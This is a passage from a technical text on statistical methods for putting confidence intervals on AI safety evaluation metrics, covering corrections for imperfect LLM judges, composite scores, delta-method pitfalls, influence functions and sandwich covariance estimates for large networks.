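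If c of the m responses to a prompt are failures, an evaluator can estimate the risk of at least one failure in k attempts without assuming any distribution. The chance that k responses picked at random from the m include no failure is C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C counts combinations. Subtracting this from 1 gives the estimate for that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the overall risk, and the spread of the per-prompt values gives the standard error. This only works for k up to m, so estimating the risk from 50 attempts with 20 responses per prompt requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

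### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

As noted earlier, an imperfect judge reports TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) on average instead of the true rate α, where TPR is the share of failures it catches and FPR its false-alarm rate. Epidemiologists, who call TPR the sensitivity of a test and 1 − FPR its specificity, have long solved this equation for α. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

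α̂ = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where r is the reported rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

Evaluators learn TPR and FPR from an audit, in which people label some responses that the judge has also labeled. Suppose the audit contains m₁ real failures and m₀ harmless responses. The three slopes are 1/J for r, −α/J for TPR and −(1 − α)/J for FPR. The three estimates come from separate responses, so their covariances are zero, and the delta method gives

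Var(α̂) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / J².

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula to build a confidence interval, after adding a few imaginary observations to each count to improve results for small samples. They simulated a judge that was right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test responses and 200 audited ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did.

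Low failure rates are harder to estimate. In the earlier case, the model fails 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of failures but flags 5% of harmless responses, so the reported rate on 40,000 prompts is about 5.9%. With an audit of 100 failures and 500 harmless responses, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the interval runs from −1.2% to 3.2%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR. For the same number of human labels, an audit with about 72 harmless responses for every failure would give the narrowest interval, but it would be only slightly narrower than this one.

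If people instead labeled 600 randomly chosen responses from the model and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judged responses. At a 3% failure rate, their condition requires a judge that is right on at least 97.3% of failures and at least 97.3% of harmless responses. They also tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and none met the condition for that data.

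Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the audit differently. It takes the judge's rate on all the responses and subtracts the judge's average error on the audited ones. Write h for the failure rate that people found in the audit and r_a for the judge's rate on the same responses. PPI and its refinement PPI++ both have the form

α̂ = h + λ(r − r_a).

Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone, plain PPI sets λ to 1, and PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance. When the audit is a random sample of the test, the Rogan-Gladen estimator has the same form with λ = 1/J, so it gives the judge's labels the most weight when the judge is least accurate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no method does better than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels.

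The Rogan-Gladen estimator has one advantage over PPI. It needs only the judge's error rates on failures and on harmless responses, so evaluators can fill an audit with failures collected elsewhere. PPI needs an audit that resembles the test, or known selection probabilities to use as weights. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the audit while holding it at 50% in the test, and found that Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased while PPI did not.

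### An audit that nearly halved a failure rate

Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to judge whether 150 small language models had refused jailbreak prompts. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%. Two of the researchers then labeled 400 responses independently, without seeing WildGuard's labels, and settled their disagreements by discussion. In the 383 responses they used to estimate rates, weighted to represent the whole test, WildGuard labeled 54.9% as failures and the researchers labeled 29.7%. WildGuard caught 97.7% of the real failures but also flagged about 37% of the responses that weren't failures.

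They corrected the average by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were failures, separately for each of two prompt sources. This brought the rate down to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. The other methods, applied to their published figures, give similar estimates but quite different intervals:

| Method | λ | Corrected failure rate | 95% interval |
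|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 29.7% | 25% to 34% |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 28.6% | 25% to 32% |
| PPI | 1 | 27.6% | 23% to 32% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.64 | 26.2% | 19% to 33% |

These intervals are a little too narrow because they are computed as if the audit were a simple random sample. Chang and colleagues' interval for the human labels alone, computed with the proper weights, is 24% to 36%. On this audit, Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge, and even the best method gains only modestly from millions of judged responses.

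The choice of method has a much larger effect on comparisons between models. Suppose WildGuard's rates for two models differ by 4 points. Multiplying both rates by the same precision shrinks the gap to 2.1 points, while Rogan-Gladen widens it to 6.6. Multiplying is correct if the judge has the same precision on both models, while Rogan-Gladen is correct if the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both. Chang and colleagues found no sign that precision varied with the training data (p = 0.32), but they had only about 16 audited responses per data recipe, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that the judge's errors are the same everywhere.

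*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one audit for two models can badly distort the comparison between them. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Rogan-Gladen with one audit for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with a separate audit for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

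Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. But a small difference in J doesn't make a shared audit safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the Rogan-Gladen estimate still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The same problem can arise when evaluators test a mitigation. Safety training that makes a model hedge its answers may change how often the judge mistakes a refusal for a failure, so evaluators should audit responses from both before and after the mitigation.

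### Composite scores from one test sample

Some organizations combine several measurements into one score and compare it with a threshold. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, study a score that averages a model's accuracy, its robustness to altered inputs and a measure of how much its predictions depend on its input features. All three come from the same test rows, so an unusually easy or hard sample can raise or lower them together.

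They derive a formula for the error that comes from ignoring this. Let σ_k be the standard error of component k and g_k the slope of the score in that component. Divide each product g_kσ_k by the square root of the sum of their squares, and call the result u_k. If R is the width of the correct interval divided by the width under independence, then

R² = 1 + (p_eff − 1) ρ̄,

where p_eff = (Σ u_k)² is the effective number of components and ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs, weighted by the products of their u's. When all components contribute equally, p_eff is simply their number. With three equal components and correlations of 0.3, R is 1.26, so an evaluator who assumed independence would report an interval about a fifth too narrow.

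For a ratio, a positive correlation between the two estimates narrows the interval, because the ratio's two slopes have opposite signs. In the filter example, p_eff is 0.03 and the correlation is 0.67, so R is 0.59 and the correct interval is much narrower than the one that assumes independence.

Sokolov and colleagues measured the coverage of bootstrap intervals in nine simulated settings. When they resampled the test rows once and recomputed every component on the same rows, the 95% intervals covered the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. When they resampled separately for each component, as if the components were independent, coverage ranged from 80.2% to 99.8%, too low where the correlations were positive and too high where they were negative.

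The effect was smaller on real credit data, where assuming independence changed the width of the interval by about 3% at most, partly because some of the correlations were negative. Their sign depended on how the researchers altered the inputs. For a logistic regression, the correlation between robustness and the feature measure was +0.60 with random noise and −0.21 when they swapped extreme values. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a correlation measured under one robustness test will hold under another.

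The effect was larger for chained systems, where the overall score is the product of two models' scores. When two models were scored on the same 300 credit applicants, their scores had a correlation of 0.71, and the interval that assumed independence was 24% too narrow. In a simulated pipeline that checks an AI agent's action before and after it happens, the correlation was 0.31 and the interval was 11% too narrow. The correct interval for the pipeline was 0.768 to 0.847, while assuming independence gave 0.773 to 0.843. A system that had to clear a threshold of 0.77 would pass under the independence assumption but not with the correct interval.

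### Where the straight line fails

The delta method fails when the gradient is zero or close to it. Suppose an evaluator measures unfairness as the squared difference between a model's failure rates in two languages, and finds 24 failures in 400 prompts in one and 22 in 400 in the other. The slope of a square is nearly zero when the difference is this small, so the delta interval for the squared difference is very narrow. Its upper limit corresponds to a gap of 1.9 percentage points, while the ordinary interval for the gap itself extends to 3.7. If the two counts were equal, the delta interval would have zero width. The evaluator can instead compute the interval for the plain difference and then square it, or keep the second-order Taylor term, which leads to a chi-squared distribution instead of a normal one. The second option can also fail. Zepeda-Tello and colleagues describe a measure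 of disease risk whose derivatives are all zero at one point.

Strong curvature also biases the estimate. The second-order term, half of g″ times the variance of p̂, approximates this bias. For the 50-attempt risk it is about −4 points, so the 78% is probably a little low. With one rate, transforming the limits of a good interval corrects the width, as it did for the 50-attempt risk. With several independent rates, an evaluator can draw each rate many times from its Beta distribution, compute the score each time, and report the middle 95% of the results. If the rates share prompts, the evaluator should resample whole prompts instead.

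The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so it can produce almost any value when J may be near zero. Fieller's method for ratios avoids this division. For each candidate α, the evaluator computes r − FPR × (1 − α) − TPR × α, which should be zero apart from noise, and keeps α if the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. When the evaluator can't tell from the audit that the judge is better than chance, this method can correctly keep every rate from 0% to 100%.

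The delta method also has a problem with estimates at a boundary. If a test finds no failures, the delta interval has zero width, just like the Wald interval. The evaluator should instead start from the exact upper bound for a test with no failures. For 200 prompts that bound is 1.49%, and the repeated-attempt formula then gives a risk of up to 53% from 50 fresh attempts. A log ratio is undefined if the mitigated model never fails, but an exact calculation still gives a bound. With 24 failures in 400 prompts before mitigation and none in a separate 400 after, the new rate is at most about 13% of the old one.

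A corrected failure rate can fall below zero when the judge flags fewer failures than its false-alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model as a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and sets the corrected share to zero whenever the raw share is below the judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Its bootstrap redraws the judge's two error rates along with the papers, which matters because the 3.2% comes from three mistakes in 94 cases. A safety evaluator who sets a rate to zero should still report the upper limit.

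The delta method is unreliable for maxima and minima near ties. Suppose a benchmark reports a model's worst failure rate over ten categories of harm, with 200 prompts in each. If one category is clearly the worst, the delta method works because the maximum has the same gradient as that category's rate. If all ten have a true rate of 3%, the highest observed rate averages about 5%, because chance determines which category looks worst. The maximum has no single gradient at a tie, and the ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable there. When Sokolov and colleagues made two components of a minimum score cross, the bootstrap interval was 27% narrower than the delta interval for one model and 23% narrower for another, but neither interval was guaranteed to be right.

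They advise looking at the components' own intervals in such cases. For the ten categories, an evaluator can compute a 99.5% interval for each, so that all ten intervals contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. The worst true rate then lies between the highest of the ten lower limits and the highest of the ten upper limits, even if some rates are tied.

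## Influence functions as a substitute for refitting

The delta method needs a formula that expresses the metric through a few estimated rates. A trained model's weights have no such formula because they come from an optimization over the whole training set. Influence functions extend the delta method's linear approximation to these cases. An influence function measures how fast a result changes when one data point gets slightly more weight, and an analyst can use these measurements to compute a standard error without retraining the model.

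### Influence in the evaluation data

Start with a fixed checkpoint and n evaluation records, each carrying weight 1/n. Write P̂ for this weighted data set and f(P̂) for the statistic. Now take a small share ε of the total weight from all the records in proportion and give it to record i. With δ_i for a data set that contains only record i, the influence of that record is

D_i = lim (ε→0) [ f((1 − ε)P̂ + εδ_i) − f(P̂) ] / ε.

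The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of the statistic as

(1/n²) Σ D_i².

The ordinary jackknife deletes each record in turn and recomputes the statistic. The infinitesimal jackknife makes a very small change to each record's weight, so it can use a derivative instead of recomputing the statistic.

For a failure rate p̂, the nudge changes the rate to (1 − ε)p̂ + εx_i, where x_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The influence is therefore x_i − p̂, the record's deviation from the mean. With 24 failures in 400 prompts, p̂ is 0.06, so each failure has an influence of 0.94 and each of the other 376 records has an influence of −0.06. The squared influences add up to 22.56. Dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives the Wald standard error, 1.2 percentage points.

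The method also handles covariances automatically. In the earlier filter example, prompt i has an influence of y_i/p̂₂ − x_i/p̂₁ on the log ratio of the new failure rate to the old one, where x_i and y_i are the results for that prompt before and after the filter. The 13 prompts that fail both times have an influence of 10, the 11 that fail only before have −16.7, the 2 that fail only after have 26.7, and the rest have zero. The squared influences add up to 5,778, which gives a variance of 0.036. The delta method gave the same variance, but needed an explicit covariance term.

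This agreement is expected because the infinitesimal jackknife, influence curves and the delta method lead to the same estimator despite their different motivations, as Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021) recount in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*. The estimator treats the statistic as approximately linear in the data and approximates the unknown population influences with influences computed from the sample.

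### Intervals for the area under the ROC curve

A harm classifier scores each response, and its user picks the threshold above which to block. To judge the classifier without fixing a threshold, evaluators often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The Wald formula doesn't apply because the AUC is an average over pairs of responses, and each response appears in many pairs.

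LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2012), in *Computationally Efficient Confidence Intervals for Cross-validated Area Under the ROC Curve Estimates*, derive the influences. Suppose the test has n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses. For a harmful response, let A_i be the share of harmless responses that score below it. For a harmless one, let B_i be the share of harmful responses that score above it. Then

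D_i = (n/n₁)(A_i − AUC) for a harmful response, and (n/n₀)(B_i − AUC) for a harmless one.

Squaring and adding these gives

SE² = V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀,

where V₁ is the variance of the A_i and V₀ the variance of the B_i.

Suppose a test of 400 responses contains 24 harmful ones, the AUC is 0.90, and both sets of shares have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is then 0.032, and the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. Doubling the number of harmless responses would cut the standard error only to 0.031, while adding 24 harmful ones would cut it to 0.023. A classical formula, which appears in *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers*, includes a term that the linear approximation drops, but here that term adds only about half a percent to the variance.

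LeDell and colleagues designed their intervals for cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, repeats this with each part held out, and averages the ten results. Each interval is for the average true AUC of those ten classifiers, so it accounts only for evaluation noise, even though the procedure involves training.

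In the published version, LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015) checked the coverage by simulation, with 5,000 repetitions for each setting. With 500 records, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 91% of the time, with the lowest coverage for the classifier with the most irrelevant features. Coverage was 92% to 93% with 1,000 records and 94% to 95% with 5,000 or more. In the worst case, the average estimated standard error was 0.024, while the standard deviation of the cross-validated AUC was 0.038. Part of that gap comes from variation between the trained classifiers, which the interval excludes by design.

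The bootstrap did better at 1,000 records, but it needed at least 400 resamples to reach 95% coverage. Each resample repeats the whole cross-validation, so 400 resamples require training 4,000 classifiers instead of ten. The influence calculation takes under half a second for 100,000 records. LeDell and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for small samples, where the computation is manageable. *Estimators of Non-Linear Cross-Validated Risks Optimized for Small Samples* (Benkeser, 2020) offers software for other estimators of the same quantity.

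They also derive a version for medical studies with several measurements per patient, in which the patient is the independent unit. A red team whose prompts share attack templates can treat each template as the independent unit by adding up the influences within it before squaring. For a plain failure rate, this gives the clustered standard error.

### From one training example to a safety metric

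The same idea applies when the records are training examples and the statistic is the vector of trained weights. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on example i at weights θ, and let θ̂(w) be the weights that minimize the average loss when example i counts w_i times:

(1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ).

Actual training sets every w_i to 1. Write g_i for the gradient of ℓ_i. At the minimum, the weighted gradients cancel:

(1/n) Σ w_j g_j(θ̂(w)) = 0.

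Raising w_i slightly has two effects on this equation. It adds more of g_i, and it moves the minimum, which changes all the gradients at a rate given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The two effects must cancel, so

(1/n) g_i + H (dθ̂/dw_i) = 0, and hence dθ̂/dw_i = −(1/n) H⁻¹g_i.

This step uses implicit differentiation, which gives the derivative of θ̂ without requiring a formula for θ̂. Multiplying by n puts the result on the same scale as D_i, so the influence of example i on the weights is −H⁻¹g_i. An example with a larger gradient moves the weights further, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat and H⁻¹ is large.

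Now let u(θ) be a safety metric, such as the average probability of a harmful response over a fixed set of prompts. By the chain rule, the influence of training example i on the metric is

I_i = −∇uᵀH⁻¹g_i.

The metric has to change smoothly with the weights. The probability of failure does, but the number of failures in greedy (non-random) responses stays constant under tiny weight changes and then jumps.

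Putting these influences into the infinitesimal jackknife gives

(1/n²) Σ I_i² = (1/n²) Σ ∇uᵀH⁻¹g_i g_iᵀH⁻¹∇u = (1/n) ∇uᵀH⁻¹F̂H⁻¹∇u,

where F̂ = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, F̂ is an estimate of the Fisher information. Statisticians call the result the sandwich formula, because F̂ sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model describes the data correctly, F̂ and H agree in large samples and the formula shrinks to (1/n)∇uᵀH⁻¹∇u. The full sandwich doesn't need that assumption. If the loss includes a penalty such as weight decay, the examples' gradients no longer average to zero, and the analyst has to subtract their mean before computing F̂.

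### Which bootstrap the formula approximates

A bootstrap resample of the training data is also a set of weights, since an example drawn twice has w_i = 2 and one left out has w_i = 0. The exact method retrains for each set. The linear approximation instead predicts

θ̂(w) ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (w_i − 1) g_i.

Everything on the right except w comes from the original fit, so one trained model is enough for any number of resamples. Drawing the resamples is also unnecessary, because Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019) prove in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* that the covariance of these predictions over all possible resamples is the sandwich H⁻¹F̂H⁻¹ (their statement omits the factor 1/n).

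The sandwich therefore estimates training-data uncertainty by approximating a bootstrap that resamples the training examples and follows the same minimum as it shifts. A real bootstrap that also started each run from a new random seed would include seed variance, which H and the gradients don't measure.

The linear approximation also misses the skew of an estimate's distribution, which the real bootstrap can reproduce with enough data, because it adds nothing to the usual normal approximation. Giordano and colleagues recommend including at least the second-order term of the Taylor series in w. They show how to compute terms of any order using a single inverse of H, but their paper has no numerical experiments.

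### When the linear approximation is accurate

Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, bound the distance between the approximate weights and the ones an exact refit would give. They assume that:

- the gradients are smooth, and the Hessian changes gradually near the fitted weights;
- the Hessian is invertible throughout the allowed region, with a limit on the size of its inverse;
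- the gradients and Hessians of single examples have bounded mean squares, though a few can be very large;
- the weights w also have a bounded mean square.

Let δ be the most that the reweighting changes the average gradient or the average Hessian anywhere in the region. If δ is small enough, the error is at most Cδ², where C grows with the number of parameters and with the cube of the limit on H⁻¹. The bound is therefore weak for a model with many parameters or nearly flat directions.

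Removing a fixed number of examples from a large data set gives a δ of order 1/n and an error of order 1/n², provided no example has an extreme gradient. Bootstrap weights change the data more, and Giordano and colleagues expect δ to be about 1/√n for well-behaved models, though they leave the proof to later work. The error would then be of order 1/n, which is still small compared with a standard error of order 1/√n. The approximation can fail badly if the reweighting puts all the weight on the example with the largest gradient.

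The bound applies only to the gap between the approximation and a refit on the same data. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the refits would produce an interval with good coverage.

In their experiments on simulated logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 coefficients, the approximation gave slightly lower estimates of prediction error than exact leave-one-out cross-validation and took about a tenth of the time. They also tried it on gene activity in mice infected with influenza, using a model with about 39,000 parameters. The initial fit took 42 seconds, and computing the Hessian took about 360. Exact cross-validation took about as long as the approximation when it needed few refits and up to ten times as long when it needed many. Inverting the Hessian took almost no time, but only because most of its entries were zero. The time to invert a dense matrix grows with the cube of the number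 of parameters, so large networks need approximations to the Hessian.

In the genomics work, common optimizers often stopped at points where the gradient was still fairly large, and there the approximation matched the refits poorly. This is expected, because the derivation assumes that the gradient is zero. It is also a warning for neural networks, which developers rarely train to an exact minimum.

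### Intervals for a single prediction

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, use the same quantities to put an interval around one numerical prediction, such as the severity score a response will receive. Let f₋ᵢ(x) be the prediction for case x after removing training example i, and let r_i = |y_i − f₋ᵢ(x_i)| be the error on that example. The interval runs from a low quantile of the values f₋ᵢ(x) − r_i to a high quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) + r_i. The errors r_i show how far outcomes usually fall from predictions, and the shifts in f₋ᵢ(x) are meant to widen the interval where the prediction depends heavily on single examples.

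Computing these exactly takes n refits. Removing an example is the same as lowering its weight from 1 to 0, so Alaa and van der Schaar approximate the refitted weights by θ̂ + (1/n)H⁻¹g_i plus a second-order term. They prove that an interval aimed at 90% coverage contains the outcome at least 80% of the time, but the proof requires infinitely many terms of the series. In tests on four small data sets, with a network of 100 hidden units, the two-term intervals covered 94% to nearly 100% of outcomes. Deep ensembles, which retrain the network several times and use the spread of the predictions, covered 0% to 24%. The ensembles' intervals left out the scatter of outcomes around the predictions, so their low coverage is weak evidence of how well they estimate model uncertainty.

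To first order, removing example i shifts a prediction by I_i/n, and the squares of these shifts add up to the infinitesimal jackknife variance. The discriminative jackknife takes a quantile of the shifts instead of adding up their squares. A typical shift is only 1/√n of the standard error, or 1% with 10,000 examples, so the errors r_i determine nearly all of the interval's width. The discriminative jackknife therefore doesn't give the standard error of a failure rate.

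This fits one of Alaa and van der Schaar's demonstrations, in which first-order intervals had the same width everywhere and only the second-order term widened them where training data was sparse. In theory, the second-order term should be much smaller than the first-order term, so its visible effect may mean that the series was inaccurate for that network. Computing time also grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters, which they say limits the method to small networks.

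### A classifier small enough to refit

A small logistic regression shows how close the formula comes to real refits. Suppose we train a harm classifier on 60 messages, 20 each with a low, medium or high keyword score, coded x = −1, 0 and 1. People labeled 4 of the low-scoring messages, 10 of the medium and 16 of the high as harmful. The model predicts a probability of harm p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)). The best fit is a = 0 and b = log 4, or about 1.386, which reproduces the labeled harm rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. The metric u is the predicted probability of harm for a high-scoring message, which is 80%.

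Each message adds p(1 − p) to the curvature of the total loss for the intercept a, and x²p(1 − p) for the slope b. The totals are 20 × (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16) = 11.4 for a and 20 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 6.4 for b, and the cross term is zero by symmetry. With y = 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the influence formula predicts that removing a message changes a by −(y − p)/11.4 and b by −x(y − p)/6.4. The metric changes by 0.16 times the sum of these two changes. For a harmless message with a high score, y − p is −0.8, so the predicted increases are 0.070 in a, 0.125 in b and 3.12 percentage points in the metric.

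| Message removed | Number of such messages | Change by formula (points) | Change by exact refit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, harmful | 16 | −0.78 | −0.81 |
| High score, harmless | 4 | +3.12 | +3.20 |
| Medium score, harmful | 10 | −0.70 | −0.72 |
| Medium score, harmless | 10 | +0.70 | +0.72 |
| Low score, harmful | 4 | +0.88 | +0.96 |
| Low score, harmless | 16 | −0.22 | −0.23 |

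The formula underestimates the changes by 2% to 8%, mainly because removing a message also removes its share of the curvature, while the formula keeps the original H. In ordinary linear regression this is the only error, and the exact change is the formula's change divided by 1 − h_i, where the leverage h_i measures how unusual the example's features are. Removing an example with a leverage of 0.5 moves the fit twice as far as the formula predicts.

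Summing the squared changes by formula gives a standard error of 7.9 points for the metric. The ordinary jackknife, which uses all the exact refits, gives 8.1, so its variance is 1.05 times as large. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) proposes this ratio as a measure of how much variance the linear approximation misses.

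An analyst who can run only a few refits can remove the data one block at a time. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) builds an interval this way, using a t distribution to allow for the small number of blocks. With ten blocks, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

A large ratio does not always mean that the sandwich estimate is too small. In the simulations of *Refined Inference for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Non-Negligible Second-Order Remainders* (2026), the jackknife improved on the sandwich in some settings but could greatly overestimate the variance when the number of parameters grew with the sample size.

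## Carrying weight uncertainty into a safety metric for a large network

The harm classifier had two weights, so inverting its Hessian took a few divisions. A language model has billions of weights, but the variance formula is the same. If u is a safety metric, ∇u its gradient with respect to the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix of the trained weights, the delta method gives

Var(u) ≈ ∇uᵀΣ∇u.

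Σ describes how far, and in which directions, the weights would have moved with a different sample of training data. The gradient converts those movements into changes in the metric. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, call any estimate of this form a Delta Variance and point out that u can be something the model never trained on. Σ depends only on the training loss and data, so a developer could compute it once and reuse it for every metric in a safety report, computing one new gradient for each.

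In practice, Σ is too large to store, and the gradient of a failure rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

### Three choices of Σ

Let H be the Hessian of the average training loss, F the Fisher information and N the number of training examples. Statistical theory gives three candidates for Σ: F⁻¹/N, H⁻¹/N and the sandwich H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N. They agree in large samples if the model is correct. For the harm classifier they agree exactly, and all three give a standard error of 7.9 points.

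The inverse Fisher, inverse Hessian and sandwich estimates can disagree badly when the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates an average severity score from 100 human ratings with a standard deviation of 2, using a loss that treats the standard deviation as 1. The Hessian H is then 1, while the Fisher F, computed from the actual gradients, is 4. The inverse Fisher gives a standard error of 0.05, the inverse Hessian gives 0.1, and the sandwich gives the correct value of 2/√100, or 0.2. Noisier ratings make the inverse Fisher's standard error smaller when it should grow, because they produce larger gradients and therefore a larger F.

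A Bayesian can read each Σ as the spread of weights that remain plausible after seeing the data. This reading needs strong assumptions, such as that there is a single best set of weights, which is generally not true of neural networks. Schmitt and colleagues therefore work out what each formula still measures, assuming only that training has reached a local minimum and that the functions are smooth.

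| Σ | Bayesian reading | Meaning under weaker assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| F⁻¹/N | Spread of plausible weights for a correct model | How unusual the metric's gradient is among the training gradients |
| H⁻¹/N | Laplace approximation, a normal curve fitted at the minimum | How far one hostile training example could move the metric |
| H⁻¹FH⁻¹/N | Spread of plausible weights for a misspecified model | How much the metric varies when the training examples' weights change slightly at random |

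When Σ is F⁻¹, ∇uᵀΣ∇u is high if changing the metric u would require a weight update unlike those the training examples produce. When Σ is H⁻¹, it is proportional to how far an attacker moves the metric by adding a training example. If the example has a small weight ε/N and pulls u toward a target that differs from its current value by δ, the metric moves by about εδ∇uᵀΣ∇u. When Σ is the sandwich, the result is the infinitesimal jackknife variance, which requires the Hessian to be invertible at the minimum but doesn't require the minimum to be unique.

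Schmitt and colleagues offer these interpretations as a fallback for when the Bayesian assumptions fail. However, only the sandwich estimator's interpretation supports an error bar. An unusual gradient may be a good reason to distrust a result, but a measure of how unusual it is is not a standard error. An evaluator who uses F⁻¹ or H⁻¹ for an interval still needs the model to be roughly correct.

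### Making Σ small enough to use

For a model with 7 billion weights, Σ has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. Even for an image classifier with 93,322 weights, Σ takes up 35 gigabytes.

The approximation that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal of F or H, one number per weight, and ignores all correlations between weights. In the harm classifier, coding the keyword score as 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1 doesn't change the predictions or their true standard errors, which are 7.9 points for both high-scoring and low-scoring messages. With the original coding, the diagonal approximation gives the correct standard errors because the two weights are uncorrelated. With the new coding, it gives 8.9 points for high-scoring messages and 4.7 for low-scoring ones. The approximation can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty,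 depending on an arbitrary choice of coding.

Kronecker factoring keeps some of the correlations within each layer. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. The method approximates the layer's Fisher matrix by combining one covariance matrix for the inputs with another for the output gradients, as *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with about 34 million, and inverting the two covariance matrices is enough to invert the approximate Fisher matrix. The usual version ignores correlations between layers.

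Researchers who apply this to language models usually shrink the problem further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. Laplace-LoRA estimates a covariance for only the thin matrices. This still takes a lot of memory, because a thin matrix with 4,096 inputs has a 4,096-by-4,096 input covariance, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method needs another low-rank step to reduce memory use. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) estimates uncertainty only for a small square matrix in each layer, which has 64 entries at rank 8. All these methods treat the pretrained weights as exact, so the resulting error bar includes only uncertainty from the fine-tuning data.

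Nearly every version also uses damping, which adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry before inverting. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), for example, the Laplace-LoRA covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, with F summed over the training examples. If training included weight decay, that penalty provides a natural λ. Otherwise the analyst must choose one, and the choice can determine the estimated variance in directions that the data barely constrain.

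The third approximation keeps only the directions that the data constrain most. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) compute the K largest eigenvalues of F or H with their eigenvectors, and give every other direction one shared value close to λ. They also calculate the approximation's worst-case error, which is zero when the Kth eigenvalue equals λ. About 600 directions were enough for their 93,322-weight classifier. Storing 600 directions for a 7-billion-weight model would take 17 terabytes.

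In their experiments, the Hessian had negative eigenvalues after training, which imply negative variances. These eigenvalues changed from one random initialization to the next, so Nilsen and colleagues treated them as noise and replaced them with the shared value. The three choices of Σ gave uncertainties that were almost perfectly correlated across images but differed in overall level. An evaluator can therefore use any of the three to rank images by uncertainty, but the choice affects the size of a standard error.

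Most of the variance for ordinary test images came from the well-constrained directions, even though inversion gives those directions the least variance. This happened because the images' gradients were close to zero in all the other directions. An image from outside the training distribution also had a substantial gradient in the poorly constrained directions, where λ largely sets the variance. Red teams look for prompts unlike anything in the safety training data, so error bars for jailbreak tests may depend heavily on λ.

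### Reusing the Adam optimizer's second moments

Most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to scale the updates. Schmitt and colleagues propose treating ν as a ready-made diagonal of F. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the metric, ∇u, at the final weights.
2. Square each entry and divide it by νᵢ + ε, where νᵢ is Adam's stored average for that weight and ε is a damping constant.
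3. Add up the results and divide by N.

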